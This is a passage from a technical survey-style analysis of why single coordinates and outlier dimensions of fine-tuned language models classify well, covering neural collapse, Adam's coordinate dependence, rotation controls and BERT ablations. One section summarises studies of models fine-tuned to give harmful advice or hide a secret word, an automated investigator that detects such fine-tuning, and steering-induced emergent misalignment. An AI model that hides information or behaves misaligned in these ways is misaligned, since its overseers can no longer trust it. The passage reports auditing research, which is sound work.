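If the values in each class follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the best cut-off is m, halfway between the class averages. A text from the upper class is misclassified if its value is more than δ/σ standard deviations below its class average. The accuracy is therefore Φ(δ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| δ | σ | Variance | Share of variance due to class | Best threshold accuracy |
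|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 20% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 26 | 3.8% | 57.9% |

When σ is 1, the coordinate with more variance is also the better classifier. But the coordinate with a variance of 26, by far the largest, classifies little better than guessing, because almost all of its variance comes from differences between texts of the same class.

Accuracy depends on the share of a coordinate's variance that comes from the class, δ²/(δ² + σ²), not on its total variance. If σ is the same for every coordinate, ranking coordinates by variance also ranks them by accuracy. For example, if all 768 coordinates have σ = 1 and the classes differ on only one, that coordinate reaches five times the average variance, the threshold for an outlier dimension, when δ is about 2.01. Its accuracy is then 97.8%. An outlier dimension is therefore an excellent classifier if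 its variance comes from the class, but it may be useless if the variance comes from word frequency.

Real models show both patterns. If the values within each class follow a bell curve, RoBERTa's QNLI accuracies imply that the class accounts for about 6% of the variance of its principal outlier dimension (59.69% accuracy) and about 66% of the variance of its best coordinate (91.84%). These estimates are rough because each accuracy is an average over four runs.

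The accuracies in the table also depend on the bell-curve assumption. Suppose that 99% of the texts in each class have a value of m + 1 or m − 1, depending on the class, and the other 1% have m + 50 or m − 50 at random. The variance is about 26 and σ is about 5, almost the same as in the last row of the table, but a cut-off at m labels 99.5% of texts correctly instead of 58%. Extreme values like these are a realistic concern. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky found heavy-tailed spread within classes in pretrained models and had to correct their accuracy formula for it (*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, 2026).

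For any distribution, Cantelli's inequality implies that a cut-off at m has an accuracy at least as high as the share of the variance explained by class. A share of 80% therefore ensures at least 80% accuracy, but a small share gives no useful guarantee.

### How training separates the classes

Lowering the cross-entropy loss tends to increase δ. With a simple linear head, the loss is 0.127 when the correct class's score leads by 2 and 0.018 when it leads by 4, so training continues to increase the lead after the model classifies an example correctly.

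The gradient gives the direction of this change. If the embedding of a class 1 text could move freely, a small gradient descent step would move it by a positive multiple of (1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. The embedding of a class 0 text would move in the opposite direction. In practice, gradient descent changes shared weights, which moves many embeddings at once and not always parallel to w₁ − w₀.

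Gradient descent may favour coordinates that already vary a lot when it learns to separate the classes. If two coordinates have the same δ/σ but one has ten times the σ, its δ is also ten times larger. Plain gradient descent then increases that coordinate's weight in the head ten times as fast, and the larger weight moves the embeddings further along that coordinate. However, the Adam-type optimisers common in fine-tuning rescale the step for each weight, which weakens the effect. This explanation is a conjecture, and the variance formula does not depend on it.

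### Neural collapse

Long training can take this separation to an extreme. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers that continued training after they had classified almost every training image correctly. They looked at the vectors entering the final linear layer and found four changes, which together they call neural collapse:

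- **Variability collapse:** the vectors in each class shrink towards their class average.
- **Equal spacing:** measured from their common centre, the class averages become equally long and spread out at the widest possible equal angles. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
- **Alignment:** the final layer's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's average.
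- **Nearest-average decisions:** the network's answer becomes the class whose average is closest.

The experiments covered 480 networks, with three architectures and seven image datasets but no text, and training lasted 300 or 350 passes over the data. The degree of collapse varied with the difficulty of the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that the within-class variance in these experiments was about 0.0001 of the between-class variance for handwritten digits, but exceeded the between-class variance for the harder ImageNet photographs.

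For C classes, equal spacing means the cosine of the angle between any two centred class averages is −1/(C − 1). With two classes this is −1, so the centred averages point in opposite directions. If the two classes are equally common, this is true even before training, because the centre c is the midpoint of the two averages. One average is at c + u and the other at c − u, where u is half the difference between them. Training adds variability collapse, which brings every embedding to one of these two points on a single line.

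Coordinate j then takes only two values, cⱼ + uⱼ and cⱼ − uⱼ. Any coordinate with a non-zero uⱼ, however small, separates the training texts perfectly. The principal outlier dimension has the largest uⱼ², but it classifies them no better than the others do. In a fully collapsed model, we should therefore expect a single coordinate to classify well, and its success does not make it special.

Complete collapse would also remove the correlation between variance and accuracy, because every coordinate that changes along the line would be equally accurate. Rudman and colleagues did find a correlation, which suggests that the collapse was incomplete, at least on the validation texts. In the 2019 study of BERT on film reviews, only about 7% of the coordinates were more than 93% accurate, which also fits incomplete collapse.

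Collapse doesn't explain why u should be largest at a coordinate that was already an outlier before fine-tuning. Papyan and colleagues' definition allows any rotation of the class averages, so it doesn't single out any coordinate.

### Partial collapse

When some spread within the classes remains, its direction matters. Suppose the spread is independent and equally large in all 768 coordinates, with standard deviation τ, and each class average is 5τ from the centre. A threshold along the class line then makes almost no errors. If u is shared evenly among the coordinates, each uⱼ is 5τ/√768, or 0.18τ, and a single coordinate is 57% accurate. A coordinate that holds a fifth of the squared length of u is 98.7% accurate. Here, an accurate coordinate is a real finding because it shows that the class signal is concentrated there.

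Now suppose the spread runs only along the class line. Every embedding equals c + tu, where t averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other and has a standard deviation of s within each class. Coordinate j then has δ = |uⱼ| and σ = s|uⱼ|. The ratio δ/σ is 1/s for every coordinate, so each is as accurate as the full embedding. With s = 0.72, that accuracy is about 92%, even though the classes are far from collapsed.

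On SST-2, a single coordinate of GPT-2 classifies about as accurately as the whole model. This could be because the class signal is concentrated in that coordinate, or because the representations vary mostly along the direction that separates the classes. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring the accuracy of the other coordinates or of arbitrary directions.

### More than two classes

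The averages of C equally common classes add up to zero when measured from their common centre, so they span at most C − 1 directions. One coordinate can still distinguish all the classes under complete collapse if each class has a different value on it, but this requires C − 1 cut-offs rather than the one needed for two classes.

Any remaining spread makes the classes much harder to separate, because they must all share one axis. The table assumes that each class average is two standard deviations from the centre, that the spread is Gaussian and equal in every direction, and that the coordinate lies entirely in the span of the class averages. The classes are evenly spaced along the coordinate, which makes the smallest gap as wide as possible.

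| Number of classes | Accuracy of one coordinate | Accuracy of the full embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 74.2% | at least 91.7% |
| 4 | 54.6% | at least 84.6% |

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on balanced tasks with 2, 3, 4 and 10 classes and measuring how much the class averages vary in each direction. If the averages become equally spaced, the between-class variance should be divided about evenly over C − 1 directions, where C is the number of classes. If the spread within classes is also similar in every direction, the best single coordinate should fall further behind the full model as C grows. If fine-tuning instead placed the whole decision on one special coordinate, one direction would account for most of the between-class variance regardless of C.

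The 2019 BERT study found that one coordinate could strongly separate four news topics, so in that model the coordinate's spread within each topic must have been small compared with the gaps between topics. The study did not vary the number of classes in the way this test requires.

When classes outnumber coordinates by more than one, the angles between the class averages cannot all be equal. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related arrangement in which the smallest margin between a class and the rest is as large as possible. This matters for predicting words from a large vocabulary but not for the GLUE tasks.

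### How far do fine-tuned language models collapse?

The usual conditions for collapse are only partly present in fine-tuning. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four: few enough classes, equal class sizes, consistent labels, and training that continues past zero error. All five GLUE tasks have few enough classes, and SST-2, QNLI and RTE are nearly balanced, but MRPC and QQP are not. The main doubt is whether training lasts long enough, because Rudman and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 for two or three passes over the data, far fewer than the 300 or more in the image experiments.

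Longer training may not help a practitioner. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, fine-tuned BERT for ten passes on SST-2, MRPC, RTE and CoLA, a GLUE task on whether sentences are grammatical. On all four tasks, with the ordinary loss, the best test score came before training accuracy reached 98.5%. A practitioner who kept the best-scoring version would have stopped before the phase in which collapse normally occurs.

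Studies usually measure variability collapse with a ratio. They multiply the within-class covariance matrix by the pseudo-inverse of the between-class covariance matrix, add up the diagonal entries and divide by the number of classes. A value near zero indicates collapse. For two classes the ratio reduces to s²/2, where s is the within-class standard deviation along the line through the two class averages, divided by the distance from the centre to a class average. With Gaussian spread, a threshold along this line has accuracy Φ(1/s), so a ratio of 0.26 corresponds to about 92%.

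Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct measurements for fine-tuned BERT in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They trained BERT-base to detect toxic comments (two classes) and to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another (three classes). The ratio fell during the first few passes and then levelled off. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

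Two details limit what these results show about sentence embeddings. The vectors had 168,960 entries for the comments and 98,304 for the sentence pairs, which is 220 and 128 times BERT's 768 coordinates. Hill and colleagues therefore seem to have concatenated the hidden states of all token positions, and the resulting vectors could remain spread out even if the sentence embedding had collapsed. They also estimated the ratio from only three random vectors each time. With normally distributed vectors and two classes, such an estimate has a standard error of at least 80% of the true value (a calculation not in the paper). Individual estimates are therefore rough, although a plateau over a long run in three seeds is harder to attribute to chance.

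*Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction* (Xie, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) measured the same ratio in RoBERTa-large on six GLUE tasks. In the pretrained model, the middle layers tended to have the lowest ratios. After full fine-tuning, the higher layers had lower ratios, and a separate classifier was more accurate when it used their hidden states. This change is expected if fine-tuning separates the classes near the head, but a lower ratio does not imply complete collapse.

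Their results for the pretrained model also support the idea that accuracy depends on variance between classes relative to variance within them. Across layers, the correlation between the ratio and classifier accuracy ranged from −0.87 to −0.98, depending on the task. A measure that used only the spread within classes correlated less strongly with accuracy on five of the six tasks. These comparisons are between layers, so they don't test the relationship for individual coordinates.

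Xie and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens except the special first one, because its ratio was much less stable. On SST-2, the pretrained first-token ratio was below 50 in most layers but above 500 in a couple of them. The ratio may be similarly unstable for Rudman and colleagues' sentence embeddings if they used that token.

Ben-Shaul and Dekel tested a different property, nearest-average decisions. In each BERT layer before the final one, they found the class whose average was nearest to each example and compared it with the model's prediction. They report that the two agreed more in deeper layers. With two classes, they can match even when each class is widely spread, because the nearest-average rule is just a cut-off halfway along the line between the averages.

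The properties of collapse can also change separately. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared BERT with three versions trained to reduce gender bias, treating gender-related words as the classes. The relationship between word averages and output weights became more uniform in all three versions, but within-class variability fell in one and rose in the other two. This is only indirect evidence for text classifiers, because their classes are labels for whole texts.

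No one appears to have published measurements of variability collapse in GPT-type models fine-tuned as classifiers, although GPT-2 gives the clearest single-coordinate result. The nearest evidence comes from pretraining. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small GPT-type models on simple stories, treating each of 29,233 possible next tokens as a class. Larger models and longer training reduced the variability within classes, but the class averages could not become equally spaced because there were far more classes than coordinates.

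*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) examined 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, differences between the same token's representations in different contexts made up 79% to 91% of the total variance. Fine-tuning therefore starts from representations that are far from collapsed, at least with tokens as the classes. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect only partial collapse from such a start. In its theoretical model, training reduces the within-class spread but must keep the final vectors close to given starting vectors. Short fine-tuning plausibly has a similar limit, though this theoretical model doesn't describe a transformer's weights.

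Even if the vectors collapsed completely on the training texts, they might not collapse on the validation texts. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows an image classifier whose vectors collapsed on training images but not on test images. Single-coordinate accuracy on held-out data therefore depends on within-class spread that measurements on the training set can miss.

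For binary tasks, the usual ratio includes only the spread along the class line. A classifier could have a ratio of 0.01 while most of its variance lay in other directions, and most of its coordinates could then be poor classifiers. The ratio also doesn't show whether collapse happened in the sentence embedding or inside the head. If the head has an extra layer, the vectors entering its final linear layer could collapse while the sentence embeddings stay spread out.

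Avidan and colleagues come closest to measuring the direction of the spread, but in pretrained models without fine-tuning. They found that variation within a class was strongly related to the directions of that class's average and the averages of its closest competing classes. In a vision model with 1,000 image classes, they randomly rotated each class's deviations around its average, which kept the size of the spread the same. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%, so the errors came from the direction of the spread and not just its size. If fine-tuned text classifiers have a similar structure, many coordinates could carry the same class information without complete collapse. Testing this requires the full within-class covariance matrix of the classifiers' sentence embeddings, or at least each coordinate's δ and σ.

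## Does the class signal sit on single coordinates or along a direction?

The loss pushes sentence embeddings along a direction, and that direction has no built-in link to any coordinate. Write d for w₁ − w₀, so that a linear head's score difference s₁ − s₀ equals d·h plus a constant. Let p be the predicted probability of class 1, and let y be 1 for texts of class 1 and 0 for the others. Since p changes with h at the rate p(1 − p)d, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the embedding is:

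(p − y)d

When p = 0.7, the gradient is −0.3d for a positive review and 0.7d for a negative one, so gradient descent pushes the embedding towards +d or −d respectively. The text determines only the size and sign of the push. Before training, the entries of d are random numbers of similar size, so the push spreads over all 768 coordinates. Without other influences, the class signal would grow along a random direction, and no single coordinate would hold much of it.

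### How much can one coordinate hold by chance?

Even in a random direction, the largest entry is well above the typical one. A random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions has a typical entry of about 0.036 and a largest entry of about 0.12, which accounts for about 1.5% of the squared length. In one draw out of twenty, the largest entry exceeds 0.144, or 2.1% of the squared length. The largest entry typically accounts for about 2% of the squared length in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, and 0.35% in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B.

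A class signal is aligned with a coordinate only if its largest entry clearly exceeds these figures. The check is to subtract one class's average embedding from the other's, square the entries and divide the largest square by their sum. Rudman and colleagues don't report the class averages, so readers can't do this from their paper. The resulting share also depends on scale, because a coordinate with large values will have a large class difference in absolute terms even if it classifies badly. The calculation is therefore worth repeating after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation within the classes.

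The accuracy of single coordinates gives a rougher check. Suppose the full embedding is 92% accurate, the spread within classes is the same in every direction, and the class averages differ along a random direction. Then even the best coordinate is only about 57% accurate. GPT-2's single-coordinate accuracy on film reviews is far higher. But if the embeddings vary mostly along the line between the class averages, as in partial neural collapse, many coordinates are accurate even when that line points in a random direction.

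In the 2019 study of BERT on film reviews, the dozens of almost equally accurate coordinates seem to come from a single class direction that favours none of them. A simple model with a random class direction reproduces the study's figures. It assumes enough spread along that direction to limit any classifier to 93.8% accuracy, plus independent noise in each coordinate about a third as large as the typical class offset. About 7% of coordinates are then more than 93% accurate, and the best reaches roughly 93.6%, as in the study. The fit is weak evidence because the model has two adjustable numbers, but it shows that one such direction can produce dozens of accurate coordinates.

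### What could favour particular coordinates?

A coordinate's variance before fine-tuning may influence how much of the class signal it ends up carrying. Plain gradient descent favours high-variance coordinates, but Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, removes much of this advantage. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so the first update moves every weight by about the same amount, regardless of its gradient's size.

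High variance could still matter under Adam because of the head's random starting weights. This is a conjecture based on GPT-2's published variance and learning rate, and it assumes an Adam-type optimiser and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common default. A typical entry of d is then 0.028. The principal outlier dimension of pretrained GPT-2 has a standard deviation of about 25, so before any training it moves s₁ − s₀ by about 0.7 from one text to the next, compared with 0.028 for a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the head would need about 1,400 updates, all in the same direction, to bring the outlier dimension's entry of d to zero. Fine-tuning may lower the loss sooner by making the coordinate's existing variation follow the class. One could test this by standardising every coordinate before the head and checking whether variance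 in the pretrained model still predicts which coordinates end up accurate.

LayerNorm's gains are another possible reason for the class signal to sit on single coordinates. The last LayerNorm turns a normalised value zⱼ into hⱼ = gⱼzⱼ + bⱼ, where gⱼ is the gain. The gradient at zⱼ is (p − y)dⱼgⱼ, and any change in zⱼ is multiplied by gⱼ again in hⱼ. A gradient step at z therefore moves hⱼ in proportion to gⱼ²dⱼ, so a coordinate with a gain of 3 moves nine times as far as one with a gain of 1 and the same dⱼ.

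If GPT-2's sentence embedding is taken after the final LayerNorm, as it is in standard implementations, the LayerNorm gain must account for part of the principal outlier dimension's large standard deviation. Normalisation limits each of the 768 values to a magnitude of about 27.7, so no coordinate can have a standard deviation above that before the gain is applied. After fine-tuning, the principal outlier dimension has a standard deviation of about 59, so its gain is at least 2.1 and probably much larger.

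Outliers can form during pretraining even without trainable gains. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 130 million parameters using several kinds of normalisation. The version without trainable gains had the most extreme outliers. This doesn't settle whether the gains in an existing model influence fine-tuning.

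### Why suspicion fell on Adam

Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so its result depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Rotating those coordinates before training and undoing the rotation afterwards doesn't change the model that gradient descent produces, but it does change the one Adam produces.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, arrived at Adam as the cause by ruling out others. They studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these reached absolute values above 6. They measured alignment with the coordinates using kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of a vector are much larger than the rest. A vector that is not aligned with particular coordinates has a kurtosis of 3. The model's hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating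 them reduced it to almost exactly 3.

They then replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats every direction alike, and the outliers remained. Rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against another possible cause, limited numerical precision, which makes computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes. They also trained models in which a fixed random rotation separated the hidden state from the computations inside the layers. These models learned as well as the original, but the outliers disappeared from the hidden state and moved to the coordinates that the layers used for their computations. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished everywhere.

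Elhage and colleagues only tentatively blamed Adam, because they did not train a model without it. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, although the SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this result conclusive, which is fair for their model, but they tested only one very small model.

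He and colleagues provide evidence from larger models. They compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with SOAP, which applies the same update in rotated coordinates that it learns during training. They also built a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers. The table shows their results for a 125-million-parameter model. Their version of kurtosis ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to 768. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the share of the total squared activation that a single outlier would need to hold to produce each value if all other coordinates were equal.

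| Normalisation layers | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Equivalent share of one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 28% |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 7% |
| Removed | AdamW | 12.0 | 12% |
| Removed | SOAP | 1.2 | 2% |

Each change reduced the outliers, and together they almost eliminated them. He et al. conclude that the extreme outliers in language models come from the combination of normalisation layers and coordinate-wise optimisers. Lower learning rates also reduced the outliers, and fine-tuning normally uses low rates (Rudman et al. used 0.00001 for most models, against 0.001 in these AdamW runs). This is a reason to doubt that a few thousand fine-tuning updates would create new outliers of the same kind.

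Adam's dependence on coordinates shows up quickly, though. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but stored their attention weights in rotated coordinates. With gradient descent, the two stayed the same apart from rounding error. With Adam, they differed after one step, and by the end the matrices that determine attention differed by a relative distance of 56%. Singh also found this divergence at the first step in LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. The rotations act on coordinates inside a layer, not on the hidden state, so the result shows that Adam is sensitive to coordinates in fine-tuning but not that Adam puts a class signal on a single coordinate.

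How Adam produces alignment is still unclear. Its first update changes every head weight by nearly the same amount, so it does not concentrate the change on a few coordinates. Most plausibly, Adam and normalisation create the large coordinates during pretraining, and fine-tuning then uses them. Fine-tuning GPT-2 once with Adam and once with gradient descent would test this. If both classifiers put the class on the same coordinate, the optimiser used for fine-tuning did not cause this.

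### The random-rotation control

The most direct way to test whether coordinates are special is to compare them with random directions. A researcher draws a random rotation matrix Q, replaces every embedding h with Qh, and reruns the threshold test on the new coordinates. Rotation preserves all distances between embeddings, and a linear classifier can do as well as before. If, over many draws of Q, the best original coordinate is much more accurate than the best rotated one, the class signal is more closely aligned with single original coordinates than with random directions.

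Applying the rotation test to outlier dimensions raises two problems. The grid of cut-offs that Rudman and colleagues used has a fixed step, so it would have to be rescaled for each new coordinate. The more serious problem is that one very large coordinate can dominate most of the rotated ones. Each rotated coordinate is a random mixture of all the original ones, so if an outlier holds 90% of the total variance, it also supplies about 90% of the variance in a typical mixture. If that outlier held the whole class signal, most rotated coordinates would classify nearly as well as it does, and the test would wrongly suggest that no coordinate was special. Standardising every coordinate before the rotation avoids this, because the outlier then contributes only about 1/768 of the variance of a typical rotated coordinate.

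No one appears to have published this control for a fine-tuned text classifier. In the closest work, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pretrained models, including Pythia-160M and four sizes of GPT-2. For each linguistic feature, they picked the coordinate that correlated best with it on one set of examples and measured the correlation on another set. They repeated this after ten random rotations and averaged the results over layers. The gap in the table is the correlation for the original coordinates minus that for the rotated ones.

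| Feature | Gap | Models with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category for a noun ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The original coordinates are only slightly better than random ones. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best possible rotation, which did far better than the original coordinates in every model on every feature. They call the original coordinates "partially canonical". A quarter of the models show no advantage for the original coordinates over random ones on the emotional ratings, which include how pleasant a word is, the feature closest to the sentiment of a review.

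These small gaps make GPT-2's result on film reviews more surprising, but the two settings differ in which hidden states they use. De Varda and colleagues averaged hidden states over tokens, leaving out the first token, and also the last if it was a punctuation mark or special token, because very large activations at those positions inflated the results. GPT-type classifiers usually use the last token's hidden state, and BERT-type classifiers the first token's. The alignment with coordinates could be much stronger at those positions.

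Work by De Varda and colleagues also supports the view that alignment is mostly learned. They compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and measured how much better the coordinates of one matched those of the other before rotation than after. In untrained models the advantage averaged 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end of pretraining it had grown to 0.014, with most of the growth coming late. They suggest, but haven't tested, a way Adam could cause alignment. Inside each layer, the network applies a non-linear function to individual units, which makes those units more likely to respond to specific features. If Adam's scaling makes a coordinate of the hidden state take most of its input from a few such units, that coordinate will respond to the same features.

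### Does the type of head explain the differences between models?

The argument from (p − y)d holds for a linear head, but not every model has one. This could explain why the principal outlier dimension classifies well in some models and badly in others. The analysis below is not a published finding. Rudman and colleagues don't describe their heads, so it assumes the standard ones in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which most researchers use.

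In that library, GPT-2 and Pythia feed the embedding straight into a linear head. BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT first pass it through another layer, which multiplies it by a matrix A, adds a constant vector a, and applies a non-linear function f to each entry. The score difference becomes v·f(Ah + a) plus a constant, where v replaces d. The gradient at the embedding is (p − y) times Aᵀ(f′ ∘ v), where f′ holds the slopes of f and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The slopes differ from text to text, so the gradients no longer all lie along the same line. The extra layer can also combine class information from several directions, which reduces the need to concentrate that information in one direction of the embedding.

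Six of the eight models fit this explanation. The principal outlier dimension works reasonably well in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which have linear heads, and poorly in BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which don't. The exceptions are ALBERT, which has the extra layer but does well, and Pythia-70M, which has a linear head but does badly. This is weak support, because if the four models that do well were picked at random from the eight, the match would be at least this good 24% of the time.

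The best coordinate's scores count against the explanation. Averaged over the five tasks, the best coordinate scores 0.43% below the full model in RoBERTa, 1.50% below in BERT and 1.90% below in ALBERT. The gap is larger in all four models with linear heads, ranging from 2.48% in GPT-2 to 10.27% in Pythia-70M. Doubtful gains on RTE shrink RoBERTa's gap but barely affect BERT's or ALBERT's. So an extra layer doesn't keep class information off single coordinates. At most, it affects whether the coordinate with the largest variance carries that information.

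Head type also coincides with model type here, because all four decoders have linear heads and all four encoders have the extra layer. Any other difference between encoders and decoders would explain the data equally well. A simple way to separate the two would be to fine-tune BERT without its extra layer and GPT-2 with one added.

### Directions after narrow generative fine-tuning

Recent work on larger models mostly fine-tunes them to generate text, and it describes the effect of fine-tuning in terms of directions from the start. The gradient argument is weaker here because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and each token's stored vector contributes its own direction to the gradient. The loss alone therefore doesn't force all examples to push along one line. If a single direction still emerges, the training examples must have something in common.

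Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such directions in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats.

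Minder and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its original version by running both on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They subtracted the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's at a middle layer and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions. They translated these average differences into words. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model. Adding the difference to the hidden states during generation made the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data.

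An automated investigator based on GPT-5 tested how much the differences revealed. It received the differences and examples of the steered text, and could ask the models five questions. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An investigator without the differences did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

In three of the smaller models, Minder and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned model's value along these directions with the original model's value, leaving everything else unchanged. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, which suggests that the direction was partly an overfitted, constant bias towards the training topic. Their control directions were differences between the hidden states of random tokens, since the network may ignore a purely random direction. Mixing ordinary text into the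 training data, even a tenth as much, made the traces much weaker, and broad chat training left little or no trace.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds its directions in a similar way. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It subtracts the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and averages the difference over many prompts. It then tests whether adding this direction to the hidden states causes misbehaviour outside the training topic.

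These directions are different from a class signal, which has to vary between texts. The average difference is a shift that fine-tuning adds to hidden states whatever the text is about. A constant shift changes a coordinate's mean but not its variance, so even a shift entirely on one coordinate wouldn't make that coordinate an outlier dimension.

Neither paper's main analyses measure how the shift is distributed over coordinates. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, one could test whether the shift's largest coordinate holds much more than 0.35% of its squared length. The first few tokens would be a good place to check, because the first token often has massive activations.

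## Do fine-tuned models depend on their outlier dimensions?

Only an intervention such as ablation can show whether a classifier uses a coordinate that predicts the class well. Several groups have removed outlier dimensions from trained models, often damaging the models severely. But they mostly removed the dimensions from every layer at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the damage.

### Readable and used

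Rearranging a linear head's score difference around each coordinate's average over many texts, μⱼ, gives one term per coordinate:

s₁ − s₀ = k + d₁(h₁ − μ₁) + d₂(h₂ − μ₂) + … + d₇₆₈(h₇₆₈ − μ₇₆₈)

Here k is the average score difference and dⱼ is the weight on coordinate j. The head picks class 1 when the total is above zero. Coordinate j's share of the score is the covariance of its term with the total, divided by the variance of the total. The shares add up to 1. A coordinate with zero weight has a share of zero, even if it predicts the class well.

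Replacing hⱼ with μⱼ deletes that coordinate's term. The effect depends on what information the other coordinates carry. Suppose a classifier with k = 0 has 40 coordinates that have equal weights and always take the same value as one another, while the rest have zero weight. Each of the 40 is as accurate as the whole classifier, but its share is only 2.5%. Deleting one term shrinks every score by 2.5% but changes no labels, and deleting 39 terms changes no labels either.

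Now suppose one coordinate's term is +10 for class 1 and −10 for class 0, and the other terms add up to noise with a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate has a share of 99%, and deleting it lowers accuracy from almost 100% to 50%.

Deleting a coordinate that supplies a large share of the scores does not always cause such a collapse. If one coordinate supplied 90% of every score and 39 copies of it supplied the other 10%, deleting it would shrink each score to a tenth of its size but leave every predicted label the same. A correct class that had led by 4 would then lead by 0.4, and its probability would fall from 98% to 60%. Accuracy would not reflect this drop, so a removal test should report the loss as well.

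We don't know which of these cases describes the GLUE classifiers. Rudman and colleagues found several coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa that are each almost enough to do QNLI, which suggests redundancy. In fine-tuned GPT-2, even a typical starting weight would give the principal outlier dimension's term a standard deviation of about 1.7, enough to move the predicted probability from 50% to 84%. GPT-2 therefore plausibly relies heavily on this dimension, but training could have shrunk the weight, and the paper does not report the trained value.

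### Removing outliers from BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the GLUE tasks and then set the LayerNorm gain and bias of coordinates 308 and 381 to zero in all 12 layers. This changes 48 of about 110 million parameters and forces both coordinates to zero in the output of every layer. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.5% to 71.7%. Removing two random coordinates instead changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 points over 1,000 draws.

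Puccetti and colleagues used the same initialisation throughout, so they repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. The table gives average accuracies over these runs, with the standard deviation for the joint removal.

| Task | Full model | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both | Without two random coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 ± 2.4 | 92.8 |
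| QNLI | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.3 | 74.5 ± 1.3 | 91.3 |
| RTE | 66.3 | 62.1 | 55.8 | 55.3 ± 4.5 | 66.6 |
| MRPC | 84.3 | 54.0 | 64.6 | 55.1 ± 16.3 | 84.3 |
| QQP | 91.1 | 89.1 | 79.8 | 74.6 ± 4.6 | 91.1 |

Fine-tuned BERT clearly depends on these two coordinates far more than on random ones, but not completely. With both removed, it keeps about 60% of its lead over always giving the more common answer on SST-2 and QNLI. On SST-2, removing 308 lowers the score by 2.0 points and removing 381 lowers it by 4.9, but removing both lowers it by 16.8, more than the sum of the separate losses, so each coordinate may partly make up for the loss of the other.

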